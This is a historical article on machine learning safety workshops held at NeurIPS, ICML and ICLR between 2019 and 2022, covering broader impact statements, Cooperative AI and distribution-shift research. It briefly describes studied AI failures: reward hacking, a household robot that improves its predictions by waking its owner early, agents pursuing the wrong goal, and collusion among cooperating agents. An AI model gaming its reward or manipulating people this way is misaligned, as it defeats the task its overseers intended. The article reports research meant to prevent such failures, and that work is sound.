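# Safety workshops at machine learning conferences in the virtual years, 2020–2022

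## How machine learning workshops work, and how they moved online

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by people. Its researchers publish most of their work at conferences. The three largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each also hosts workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single research topic with their own organizers. From 2020 to 2022, when the COVID-19 pandemic kept the conferences wholly or partly online, researchers who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm gained several workshops. Some dealt with the broader impacts of research or with cooperation between agents. Others dealt with robustness, a system's ability to keep working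 under attack or on unusual inputs, and with distribution shift, which occurs when a model is given data unlike the data it learned from. In December 2022, NeurIPS hosted a workshop titled "machine learning safety".

### Who gets a workshop

Any group of researchers may propose a workshop. NeurIPS (2020) invited proposals on any topic "relevant to an appreciable fraction of the NeurIPS community". Organizers had to publicize the program and moderate it on the day. The conference gave each workshop 15 free registrations per day but did not pay for speakers' travel, which some earlier workshops had funded with outside money.

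*Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) limited proposals to three pages on the workshop and two on its organizers. Proposers listed their speakers and said which had already agreed, estimated attendance, named the problems on which they hoped to see progress, and supplied a slogan of up to 140 characters. The workshop chairs then appointed reviewers, who weighed the importance of the topic, the quality of the speakers, the time left for discussion, the team's experience and diversity, and what set the workshop apart from the hundreds before it. The chairs made the final choice by consensus rather than simply adding up scores. Chairs could not organize workshops, organizers could not give talks at their own workshops, and reviewers could not judge proposals from anyone at their own organization, which for a large company meant anyone in it worldwide.

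The chairs gave no weight to a workshop's history, so new workshops competed equally with established series. When several strong proposals covered similar topics, the chairs accepted only one and left any merger to the organizers. Goldenberg, Nakashole and colleagues (2021) explained in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Workshops* that the chairs had also tried to balance research areas, which increased competition in popular ones such as federated learning (training one model on data that stays with many separate owners). That may have helped proposals on safety, which the chairs did not list among the crowded topics.

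NeurIPS accepted 51 of 111 workshop proposals in 2019 (Packt Hub, 2019). The 2021 chairs, Goldenberg and colleagues, accepted 60 of 131 and would have taken more if the technology had allowed them to live-stream so many events at once. The 2022 chairs, Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022), accepted 63 of 106. A proposal in the virtual years therefore had roughly an even chance. The acceptance rate is much lower today, with 102 of 477 proposals accepted (NeurIPS, 2026).

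### Papers that do not count as publications

Most workshops invite short papers, and each has its own call for papers. The *Offline Reinforcement Learning Workshop* (2020), a NeurIPS meeting on training decision-making systems from recorded data, was typical. Its organizers accepted up to eight pages but urged authors to submit four to six so that reviewers could give better feedback. Authors and reviewers were both anonymous, and unfinished work was welcome. For NeurIPS workshops in general, Sedghi and colleagues wanted every paper to get three reviews and no reviewer to have more than three papers.

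The papers were also non-archival, meaning that they did not count as formal publications and their authors could submit them elsewhere later. Machine learning conferences generally refuse work that has already appeared in a formal venue, so publishing a paper in an archival workshop would usually rule it out for a main program. In 4Paradigm's *New In ML 2019* (2019), the organizers of a NeurIPS workshop for newcomers explained that authors would get coaching and could then revise their papers and submit them to NeurIPS the following year. In 2022 the chairs still expected each workshop to announce whether its papers were archival. By 2026 all NeurIPS workshop papers were non-archival, according to *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026).

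Acceptance at a workshop is a weaker sign of quality than acceptance at the main conference. The number of workshop papers on a topic is better evidence of how many people are interested in it than of what they have found.

A new research area needs interest first, though. NeurIPS described workshops as a "structured means of bringing together people with common interests to form communities", and credited good ones with defining a subfield's common problems. Organizers set the area's scope when they write the call for papers. They also choose the speakers, and their audience has already registered for the conference. Proposers often say openly that they want to build up a research area. At ICML 2020, a workshop on learning from graph-structured data had the stated aim of turning a fast-growing area into "a healthy and vibrant subfield". The organizers of another, on data with missing values,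 hoped to give their topic momentum with what they believed was the first workshop of its kind in recent years. The audience also mattered to safety researchers because it included people who build the systems whose safety is in question.

### The starting point: Safe ML at ICLR 2019

These conferences held workshops on safety topics before the pandemic. ICML's series on human interpretability, the study of how to make a model's workings intelligible to people, reached its fifth edition in 2020, and its series on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning began in 2019. ICLR ran a single track for workshop papers until 2019, when it introduced workshops on separate topics. One of the first was Safe ML. Krakovna (2019), who organized it with several colleagues, wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of the main goals was to bring together the communities working on near-term and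 long-term safety.

Near-term safety concerns the faults of systems already in use or close to it, such as an image classifier that a doctored picture can fool. Long-term safety concerns more capable future systems, and above all value alignment, the problem of getting such a system to pursue what people actually want. Part of the interest in long-term safety comes from concern about existential risk, or x-risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Krakovna's report on the workshop does not use the term.

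To get both communities into one program, the organizers divided the field by the kind of task instead of by time horizon:

- Specification means defining the purpose of the system. Here the organizers put reward hacking (a system collects its reward without doing the job), side effects, preference learning and fairness.
- Robustness means designing the system to withstand disturbances. This covered adaptation, verification, worst-case behavior and safe exploration.
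- Assurance means monitoring and controlling what the system does, through interpretability, monitoring, privacy and interruptibility (whether people can stop it).

This scheme grouped fairness, a worry about present-day systems, with reward hacking, and privacy with interruptibility. Each area had one invited and one contributed talk. In the robustness session, Ian Goodfellow spoke about adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. Most research on them dealt with tiny changes to a data point, and Goodfellow urged the audience to consider other kinds of attack. Cynthia Rudin, speaking on assurance, argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate.

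David Krueger's contributed talk is an example of work from the long-term side. Krueger and his co-authors studied learning systems that can do better at their task by changing the situation they face. In their example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could make the prediction easier by waking the owner early. The paper demonstrated this kind of behavior in experiments and showed a way to avoid it.

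The panelists found some links between the two communities. One argument was that a system that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for its reward function, so work on adversarial robustness could also help with value alignment. The panelists thought better interpretability would help with every safety problem. One caution was that similar problems may not have similar solutions, and a fix for a near-term problem might be too narrow to help with value alignment.

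About 100 people came, which Krakovna called a pretty good turnout. The papers were less balanced than the program, because the organizers chose the invited speakers and headings, but the papers reflected what people in machine learning were already working on. Of the 35 accepted papers, 5 dealt with long-term safety. Fourteen of the other 30 were about adversarial examples, because half of the near-term submissions were. Few of those who submitted papers in 2019 worked on value alignment.

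### The move online

ICLR was the first of the three conferences to cancel its physical event. It had planned to meet in Addis Ababa in April 2020 but called off the gathering on 10 March, according to Synced (2020), a technology news site. In its announcement, ICLR (2020) asked for a five-minute video for every accepted paper and cut the registration fee to 50 dollars for students and 100 dollars for everyone else. The final dates were 26 April to 1 May, according to ICLR's *The Eighth International Conference on Learning Representations* (2020).

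ICML had called for papers for a meeting in Vienna from 12 to 18 July, and its schedule set 8 March for decisions on workshop proposals. Later in March, ICML (2020) moved everything online, with recorded talks and live questions, but kept the July dates. Workshop organizers had therefore planned to meet in Vienna and now had to rework their programs for an online format.

NeurIPS had more time. Its call for workshops still listed the Vancouver Convention Center as the venue, but the conference decided in June to go virtual, according to its announcement, reposted in *NeurIPS 2020* (Williams, 2020). It ran from 6 to 12 December with 60 workshops, according to *Neural Information Processing Systems Online Conference 2020* (NeurIPS, 2020).

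Attendance rose. ICLR had over 5,600 participants, up from 2,700 the year before. ICML's *Getting Started* (2020) gives that conference's total as more than 10,800 people from 75 countries. Larochelle (2020), the general chair of NeurIPS, announced over 20,000 registrations, compared with roughly 13,000 in 2019. These figures are hard to compare with those of a physical meeting, because someone who pays a reduced fee to attend from home may watch only two talks, while someone who flies in will probably stay the week. The totals also don't show how many people attended workshops.

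Little changed in 2021. ICLR's home page, *The Ninth International Conference on Learning Representations* (2021), lists the conference as virtual only, on 3–7 May, and ICML's, *The Thirty-Eighth International Conference on Machine Learning* (2021), lists it as virtual only, on 18–24 July. NeurIPS (2021) made online workshops the default for its December meeting and would allow at most one a day to meet in person or in a mixed format. It also added a selection criterion that required proposers to explain how they would run the event online and keep an audience engaged.

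### A workshop day on the screen

The first workshop on Cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can help agents improve their joint welfare, took place at NeurIPS on Saturday, 12 December 2020. The schedule began with a welcome at 8:20 a.m. US Eastern time, followed by five half-hour keynote talks from 9:00 to 11:30. The speakers had recorded their talks in advance, and participants could watch them before the workshop.

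The live part started at 11:30 with a general question session, and then each keynote speaker had 15 minutes. Participants typed their questions into the website Sli.do. At 1:00, researchers presented posters on their workshop papers for an hour in Gather Town. A recorded panel discussion and four short recorded talks on selected papers followed, and live closing remarks began at 3:45. About two and a half hours of the nearly seven-and-a-half-hour program were live. In Beijing the live questions began at 12:30 a.m., so recordings were the only convenient way for participants there to follow much of the day.

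The organizers used Gather Town to reproduce informal contact between attendees, the hardest part of a conference to move online. It shows a two-dimensional map on which each person steers a small figure and talks by video with others nearby. Larochelle hoped that it would bring back the walk from poster to poster and the chance meetings in hallways. For the main conference's poster sessions, NeurIPS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) told authors to present on the map to up to four people and to switch to a Zoom call if more came. The conference deleted its text chats after two weeks and did not record what people said in Gather Town. Any acquaintances that began there left almost no record, so it is difficult to judge how well online workshops helped form communities.

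NeurIPS dropped virtual poster sessions in 2022 because its leaders had "found them ineffective for virtual engagement" (Koyejo and Mohamed, 2022, *Get Ready for NeurIPS 2022*). It kept recorded talks and live streams.

### The return to physical venues

ICLR stayed online for a third year in 2022, offering only virtual passes for its meeting of 25 to 29 April. ICML was the first of the three to return in person. ICML (2021) had announced an in-person conference with virtual elements, and it met at the Baltimore Convention Center from 17 to 23 July, with masks for everyone who registered and face shields for poster presenters, according to ICML's *The Thirty-Ninth International Conference on Machine Learning* (2022). Many doctoral students attended their first physical conference that year, according to AIhub's *Artificial intelligence in 2022* (2022).

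Mohamed and Koyejo scheduled NeurIPS 2022 as a week in New Orleans, from 27 November to 3 December, and a virtual week, from 5 to 9 December. Workshops in New Orleans met on 2 and 3 December, and their talks had to be recorded beforehand for online attendees. In *Getting Ready for NeurIPS (1)*, Mohamed and Koyejo (2022) added a third workshop day, 9 December, for online-only events.

Proposers could say which format they preferred. Sedghi and the other chairs had expected many to ask for New Orleans, but a substantial number preferred the virtual day or would accept only that. The chairs placed 48 workshops in New Orleans and 15 online, including the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety.

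## NeurIPS 2020: broader impact statements and the first Cooperative AI workshop

In its first virtual year, NeurIPS also began requiring everyone who submitted a paper to consider how their work might affect society. The rule appeared in the 2020 call for papers, issued in February, and led to a workshop, several studies of how researchers responded and, a year later, a different rule.

### The 2020 requirement

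NeurIPS told authors to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement would not count toward the eight-page limit (NeurIPS, 2020). If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the discussion was not applicable. Reviewers had to check whether a paper dealt with its impact adequately, but they could not reject it because of that section alone.

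A separate ethics review could lead to rejection. Ordinary reviewers judged a paper's technical merit and flagged any ethical concerns. Flagged papers would then need approval from a second group with expertise in ethics, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020). In practice the program chairs sent that group only the 13 flagged papers that also had strong technical reviews. The chairs rejected four of these and accepted seven on conditions, according to their own account, reproduced on the blog Computational Complexity (2021). Some authors had to discuss risks more clearly in their broader impact section, and others had to remove problematic datasets. NeurIPS had received more than 9,400 full papers that year, so the ethics advisers saw about one in 700, and most authors encountered the new policy only when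 they wrote their statement.

### A workshop on the new rule

The rule divided researchers, as Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020) described in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*. Supporters saw it as a first step toward making ethical reflection part of research. Critics worried that AI researchers are poorly placed to recognize the effects of their work, because doing so may take different expertise and the involvement of other people.

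The five organizers held a workshop on the question at NeurIPS on 12 December 2020. Carolyn Ashurst worked on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Rosie Campbell worked at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. Deborah Raji was at Mozilla, Solon Barocas at Microsoft, and Stuart Russell, who gave the closing remarks, at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

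They gave most of the day to panels. In an account with the same title as the event, Campbell (2021) explained that researchers had mostly argued about impact statements on social media, where their disagreements were not always productive. After a keynote by Hanna Wallach of Microsoft, the first panel discussed ethical oversight in peer review. It included Iason Gabriel, who had chaired the NeurIPS ethics review, and Brent Hecht, who had argued in 2018 that peer reviewers should consider the negative effects of computing research. Another panel discussed harms from AI research.

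A session first announced as a debate on predictive policing became a broader one on controversial applications. Its panelists included Cynthia Rudin, who had spoken at Safe ML the year before. In the afternoon, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and four others discussed when to publish language research that someone might misuse. The last two panels covered ways to anticipate risks and the duties of others in the research system. Their speakers included a research funder and an editor from *Nature*. The organizers also accepted 15 short papers.

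### How authors responded

For one of those papers, *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) circulated an anonymous online questionnaire through email lists, Slack channels and social media. They asked people who had submitted to NeurIPS how they wrote their statements and what they thought of the rule, and asked people who had not submitted some of the same questions. Of the 50 respondents, 72% were academics and about three quarters had submitted a paper.

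Most respondents spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it with their co-authors and no outside help. More than 75% believed that reviewers had ignored it completely. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it, and 92% said examples would have helped. They were split on whether "broader impact" was the right framing, with 56% against and 44% in favor. Some valued the exercise for making them reflect, but one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The survey had only fifty volunteers out of thousands of submitters, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer, so it is more useful for showing the range of reactions than for its percentages.

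The statements themselves are better evidence. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected them from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted any statement longer than 60 words as a real attempt, read the 361 shorter ones, and found 185 opt-outs, or 10% of the papers. The rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimization, but only 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Three quarters of the theory papers therefore included some discussion of impact, although NeurIPS had told their authors they could skip it.

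The average statement was 169 words long, close to the 191 words of the example NeurIPS had given authors. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, while words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Counting words cannot distinguish a careful account of a harm from a passing mention. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) instead read a sample of 300 statements and sorted them by theme, including how specific authors were about consequences and how certain they sounded.

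The workshop paper *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) gave the critics more support. It examined 35 preprints of papers accepted at NeurIPS. Some authors treated a technical advance as a benefit in itself, or counted only benefits to companies and governments. Others put the responsibility on later users or engineers, including one team that wrote that whether its work did good or harm depended on the users' motivation. The paper also found authors who admitted uncertainty, considered several affected groups or gave concrete examples of failure. The sample was small and included only authors who had posted their papers early, but the paper describes poor statements in detail.

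### Are researchers the right people to ask?

In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) accepted much of the objection, acknowledging that computer scientists usually lack training in predicting social effects and that even specialists find it hard when one method has many possible uses. They cited an experiment in which a British funding agency asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects. Few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most kept to minor matters such as laboratory safety, and said in interviews that they had felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who considered broader risks had brought in specialists from other fields.

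They replied that researchers who built a method still know things outsiders don't, and are well placed to suggest how others might apply it and where it will fail. If researchers write this down early, social scientists and policymakers have more time to work out the consequences. On this view, a statement can be useful without being a complete forecast. Prunkl and colleagues worried that the requirement might suggest otherwise, and so trivialize the task or give readers a false sense of security.

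They proposed four kinds of improvement:

- Transparency: conferences should explain what the statements are for and how reviewers assess them.
- Guidance: authors should get examples, training and access to ethics experts, and reviewers should get clear criteria.
- Incentives: conferences could include the statements in peer review, offer prizes for good ones and encourage authors to cite them.
- Deliberation: organizers should collect data on the results and discuss in public whether to keep the rule.

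The reply is more convincing about technical limitations than about effects on society, where the nanoscience experiment supports the critics. It also leaves a timing problem, which Prunkl and colleagues acknowledged. Authors write the statement after finishing the research, whereas a funding agency or university ethics board can ask for changes before it begins. Several of the co-authors had also published a guide to writing the statements, which NeurIPS recommended to authors, so they had taken part in the process they were analyzing.

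### From the statement to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, program chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. They based this on an author survey, the talks at the Broader Impacts workshop, similar efforts elsewhere and conversations with researchers. The workshop therefore had some documented influence on the rule, though the chairs did not say which of its arguments persuaded them.

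The new checklist asked whether authors had described the limitations of their work, supplied code and data, and discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable, and a "no" was not grounds for rejection. The chairs told reviewers to reward candor about harms, which addressed one of the bad incentives that Prunkl and colleagues had described. But any discussion of impact now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine to make room. Authors could still use the extra page for other material, such as another experiment.

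Ethics review grew at the same time. Raji, one of the workshop's organizers, became ethics review co-chair for 2021. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) reported that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Every flagged paper went to a pool of 105 ethics reviewers, whatever its technical merit. The chairs rejected one paper and accepted eight on conditions, all of which the papers' authors met.

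In 2021, reviewers disagreed widely about which papers to flag for ethics review. In an experiment on consistency, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. When two ethics specialists reviewed the same paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it raised an ethical issue. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers had missed, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

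The 2022 chairs invited 328 people to help with ethics reviews and released a first draft of a code of ethics, according to NeurIPS (2022). Reviewers flagged 474 papers that year (4.4% of submissions) and 502 in 2023 (3.8%), according to NeurIPS (2023).

The 2026 rule keeps the 2021 approach. NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist but no section on broader impacts. Authors should still consider possible negative effects and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. A code of ethics now supports the checklist and, among other things, excludes research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Ethics reviewers can comment on a flagged paper but cannot reject it, though the program chairs can in extreme cases.

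### The first Cooperative AI workshop

On the same Saturday as the Broader Impacts workshop, another group tried to establish a new research area. *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020) invited work on how AI could help people and machines cooperate on problems ranging from sharing a road to preparing for a pandemic. Thore Graepel, Yoram Bachrach and Kate Larson of DeepMind organized the workshop with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University, Vincent Conitzer, Dario Amodei, the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI governance at Oxford.

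Several people were involved in both efforts. Dafoe had co-written the reply by Prunkl and colleagues. NeurIPS (2020) lists Hadfield on the program committee of the Broader Impacts workshop. The Partnership on AI co-hosted that workshop and sponsored the Cooperative AI workshop. Russell co-wrote four of the 26 papers accepted for the Cooperative AI workshop. But the two programs overlapped for most of the day, so nobody could follow both live in full.

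The keynote speakers came from several disciplines. Peter Stone talked about agents that must work with teammates they have never met. Hadfield argued that human cooperation depends on rules that third parties enforce, and that agents should train in environments with such rules. James Fearon, a political scientist, distinguished playing a given game well from designing a better one, and asked whether an AI could help write a constitution. Kraus presented agents that assist human operators, such as specialists who supervise medical care in patients' homes. William Isaac asked whether cooperation could make AI and society fairer.

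Cooperative AI, the workshop's website, lists four best papers:

- *Too many cooks* used Bayesian inference to coordinate agents that work together.
- *Learning Social Learning* dealt with agents that learn from others.
- *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* compared two ways for a machine to serve a person whose goals it does not fully know.
- *Watch-And-Help* set a challenge in which an AI has to perceive what a person is doing and then help.

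In another accepted paper, Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied collective-risk dilemmas, in which members of a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. They found that delegating the decision to autonomous agents promoted cooperation. Another accepted paper, by Jonathan Gray, Adam Lerer, Anton Bakhtin and Noam Brown, described a program that reached human-level performance in no-press Diplomacy, a version of the board game in which players form and break alliances without talking.

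At least five of the 26 papers, including all four of Russell's, were on value alignment. They covered learning or comparing reward functions, or helping people whose goals a machine must infer. Although the workshop did not have "safety" in its title, it attracted about as much work of this kind as Safe ML, which had accepted 35 papers, five of them on long-term safety.

### Four capabilities for cooperation

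Graepel and Dafoe opened the workshop with a talk based on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020), a long paper they had written with six colleagues. They argued that machine learning had paid too much attention to contests such as chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Using a rough keyword classification of papers, they estimated that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

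They also separated cooperation from alignment. Alignment concerns a "vertical" relationship, in which a machine should do what its human principal wants. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" relationships between parties whose interests all count, and it takes their basic preferences as given. Success in one area therefore does not guarantee success in the other. For example, two assistants could each serve their owners faithfully and still fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. The organizers of the 2022 ML Safety Workshop later counted cooperation as part of systemic safety.

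Dafoe and colleagues organized the problems around four capabilities, which they illustrated with simple games. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the first two may not be enough. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

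If Column cooperates, Row gets 1.5 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and loses 0.5 by cooperating. Row therefore does better by defecting in either case, and so does Column. So both defect and get 0 each, although each would get 1 if both cooperated.

Understanding means taking account of the other party's beliefs, preferences and likely behavior. It can be enough when interests agree. For example, a researcher who is willing to join a colleague on either of two projects only needs to know which one the colleague prefers. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players may understand the situation perfectly and still defect.

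Communication helps when players need to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who tries it alone does worse than one who hunts hare. If one announces "stag" and the other believes it, both have reason to follow through. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate gives the other player little reason for trust, because the player who made it still gains by breaking it.

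Commitment makes a promise credible. Suppose Row can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column does. Column then gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it cooperates. Contracts, reputations and physical constraints can all bind a player this way.

Institutions are the rules and norms around the players, and they can change the game. If a court fined every defector more than 0.5, cooperating would give a player a higher payoff whatever the other player did. Repeated play can have a similar effect, because each player can respond to a defection by defecting in the next round. Dafoe and colleagues cited Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

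### When cooperation does harm

Dafoe and colleagues warned that the same skills can hurt people, because a group that cooperates well can use its ability to exclude others, and because some cooperative capabilities are close to coercive ones. Commitment can be coercive in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who can credibly commit to going straight prevents a crash, but only by forcing the other to give way and take the worse payoff.

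Dafoe and colleagues also listed collusion among the dangers, as did the workshop's website. One accepted paper presented faster algorithms for computing collusive strategies in games of pure conflict. Whether such a result does good depends on who colludes and against whom. Dafoe and colleagues wanted the field to include research on anticipating and reducing these harms from the start. They also admitted that training an agent to cooperate may be difficult without also teaching it to compete and coerce, so the problem extends beyond misuse by bad actors.

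### The 2021 workshop and the Cooperative AI Foundation

NeurIPS hosted a second Cooperative AI workshop in 2021. Its organizers included Jakob Foerster and four contributors to the first workshop: Natasha Jaques, who had moderated the live questions; Edward Hughes, who had co-written the paper on open problems; Noam Brown, who had co-written the Diplomacy paper; and Kalesha Bullard, who had reviewed submissions. The area also gained a charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation and keeps the 2020 workshop's program on its website.

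## Workshops on robustness and distribution shift, 2020–2022

Machine learning conferences held workshops on robustness before the pandemic, and they added several more from 2020 to 2022. Much of the work dealt with distribution shift.

### A tumor classifier at a new hospital

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the data shift for ordinary reasons, such as a new camera, country or year. One consists of 455,954 small images cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes at five hospitals. The task is to predict whether an image contains tumor tissue. Half do, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

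A standard classifier trained on three of the hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of new images from those hospitals, but 70.3% of images from a hospital not included in its training data. Earlier research suggested that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. The two figures come from different images, so the new hospital's slides may also be harder to classify. For some other datasets, Koh and colleagues checked whether the new data was harder by training a second model partly on data from the new setting. On satellite images, the second model was 48.6% accurate in its worst region, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary model, so the shift accounted for about 16 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of the ordinary model's errors.

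Koh and colleagues define such shifts by treating data as a mixture of domains, which here are hospitals. The training distribution is the sum of q_d × P_d over all hospitals, where P_d is the distribution of data from hospital d and q_d is that hospital's share of the training data. The test distribution has the same form with different shares. The new hospital's share is 0 in training and 1 in the test.

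In a subpopulation shift, every domain appears in the training data but some are rare, and the aim is for the model to do well even on the domain it handles worst. One model for detecting toxic online comments was 92.2% accurate on average, but 56.0% accurate on comments mentioning the demographic group it handled worst.

Two other lines of research aim to limit the damage when a model receives unfamiliar data. Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing that an input is unlike the training data, so that the system can refer it to a person. Calibration means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. If the tumor classifier's average confidence were 93% at every hospital, it would match the classifier's accuracy at the first three but be 23 points too high at the new one, and the doctors there would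 get no warning.

Koh and colleagues also tried three algorithms designed to make models more robust to shifts. At the new hospital, all three did worse than standard training, with accuracies of 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%. The third, Group DRO, trains a model to do well on whichever group it currently handles worst. It raised the worst-group score on toxic comments from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the average.

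### Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning, 2019–2021

The ICML workshop series on these problems began in Long Beach on 14 June 2019. The first organizers were Yixuan (Sharon) Li of Facebook, Balaji Lakshminarayanan of DeepMind, Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and Justin Gilmer of Google Brain (ICML, 2019). In *Call for Papers*, Lakshminarayanan (2020) announced the second edition, with Jasper Snoek replacing Gilmer. The organizers held it online and moved the paper deadline from 22 May to 14 June because of the pandemic. Silvia Chiappa of DeepMind and Sebastian Nowozin of Microsoft Research joined the 2020 organizers for the 2021 edition, which was also online (ICML, 2021).

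The three calls for papers share much of their text, including the example of a network that learned to read handwritten digits and then labels a picture of a cat with high confidence. In 2020 the organizers dropped security from the list of topics, added benchmarks for distribution shift, and asked for methods that cope with changes in time, place, hardware and image quality as well as deliberate attacks. In 2021 they added the search for causal mechanisms, on the idea that a model that has learned what causes what should depend less on accidental features of its training data. They also changed the wording about models in open environments from "reliably predict" in the first two calls to "safely deployed" in the third.

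The organizers of ICML's workshop *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* first asked for benchmarks nine months before WILDS came out. Shiori Sagawa, one of its two lead authors, gave an invited talk at the 2021 workshop. The organizers split that year's more than 100 listed posters into one live session for Europe and Asia and another for the Americas. One poster, *Accuracy on the Line*, reported a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, which suggests that ordinary progress in machine learning also improves robustness. Another reported that methods for out-of-distribution detection perform inconsistently across datasets. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* dealt with a different failure, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

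### DistShift: bringing in the users

Sagawa and Pang Wei Koh, the other lead author of WILDS, also helped start the Workshop on Distribution Shifts (DistShift) at NeurIPS. The workshop met online on 13 December 2021. Their co-organizers, according to NeurIPS (2021), were Fanny Yang, Hongseok Namkoong, Jiashi Feng, Kate Saenko, Percy Liang, Sarah Bird and Sergey Levine.

The organizers wanted to bring together people who develop methods and people who encounter distribution shifts in their own work. In their call for papers, *Connecting Methods and Applications*, they especially welcomed work from fields that machine learning researchers seldom discuss, such as education and conservation. Authors could describe a real shift and its effects without proposing a new algorithm. The speakers included Suchi Saria, who works on machine learning in health care, and Ernest Mwebaze of Sunbird AI, a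 nonprofit that builds AI for social good. Andrew Beck, a pathologist and co-founder of PathAI, was on the panel.

One of the talks on selected papers compared methods for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. A hospital that adopts a model usually has no labeled images to check it with. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, a poster listed by NeurIPS, addressed this problem. Saurabh Garg and four co-authors used labeled data from the original setting to choose a confidence threshold, then estimated accuracy in the new setting as the share of unlabeled examples above it. Their estimates were closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods.

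The second DistShift met in New Orleans on 3 December 2022. Sagawa, Koh, Yang and Namkoong stayed on as organizers, and NeurIPS's *Workshop on Distribution Shifts* lists six new ones: Chelsea Finn, Masashi Sugiyama, Jonas Peters, Jacob Eisenstein, Rebecca Roelofs and Yoonho Lee. They accepted 96 papers, according to NeurIPS (2022). The speakers again came from several fields and included Markus Reichstein, who studies ecosystems and climate, Sara Beery, who builds tools for monitoring wildlife, and the linguist Alicia Wassink. Most of the selected talks were still about methods, though one was about predicting people's careers and another about models that amplify biases in their data.

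### Does unlabeled data help?

ICML 2022 hosted two workshops on distribution shift. ICML's *Shift happens* (2022) invited researchers to contribute tests for image classifiers to a shared collection. Elan Rosenfeld, Saurabh Garg, Shibani Santurkar, Jamie Morgenstern, Hossein Mobahi, Zachary Lipton and Andrej Risteski organized Principles of Distribution Shift, which met in Baltimore on 23 July. They wanted to establish which kinds of shift occur in practice and which of them allow a model to generalize at all, according to ICML's *Principles of Distribution Shift (PODS)* (2022).

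Two of the talks reported negative results. Jacob Steinhardt had planted defects in models and found that common tools for explaining a model's decisions rarely revealed them. Sagawa presented WILDS 2.0, an update that adds unlabeled data, and concluded in the abstract published by ICML that existing methods "fail to improve out-of-distribution performance".

Unlabeled data is attractive because it is easy to collect. Hospitals accumulate slides in their daily work, but labeling them takes a pathologist's time. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten datasets and tested three families of methods in more than 600 experiments. Domain-invariant methods train a model to represent data from different domains in the same way. In self-training, a model labels the new examples and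 then learns from its own labels. Self-supervised methods first train a model on an artificial task that needs no labels.

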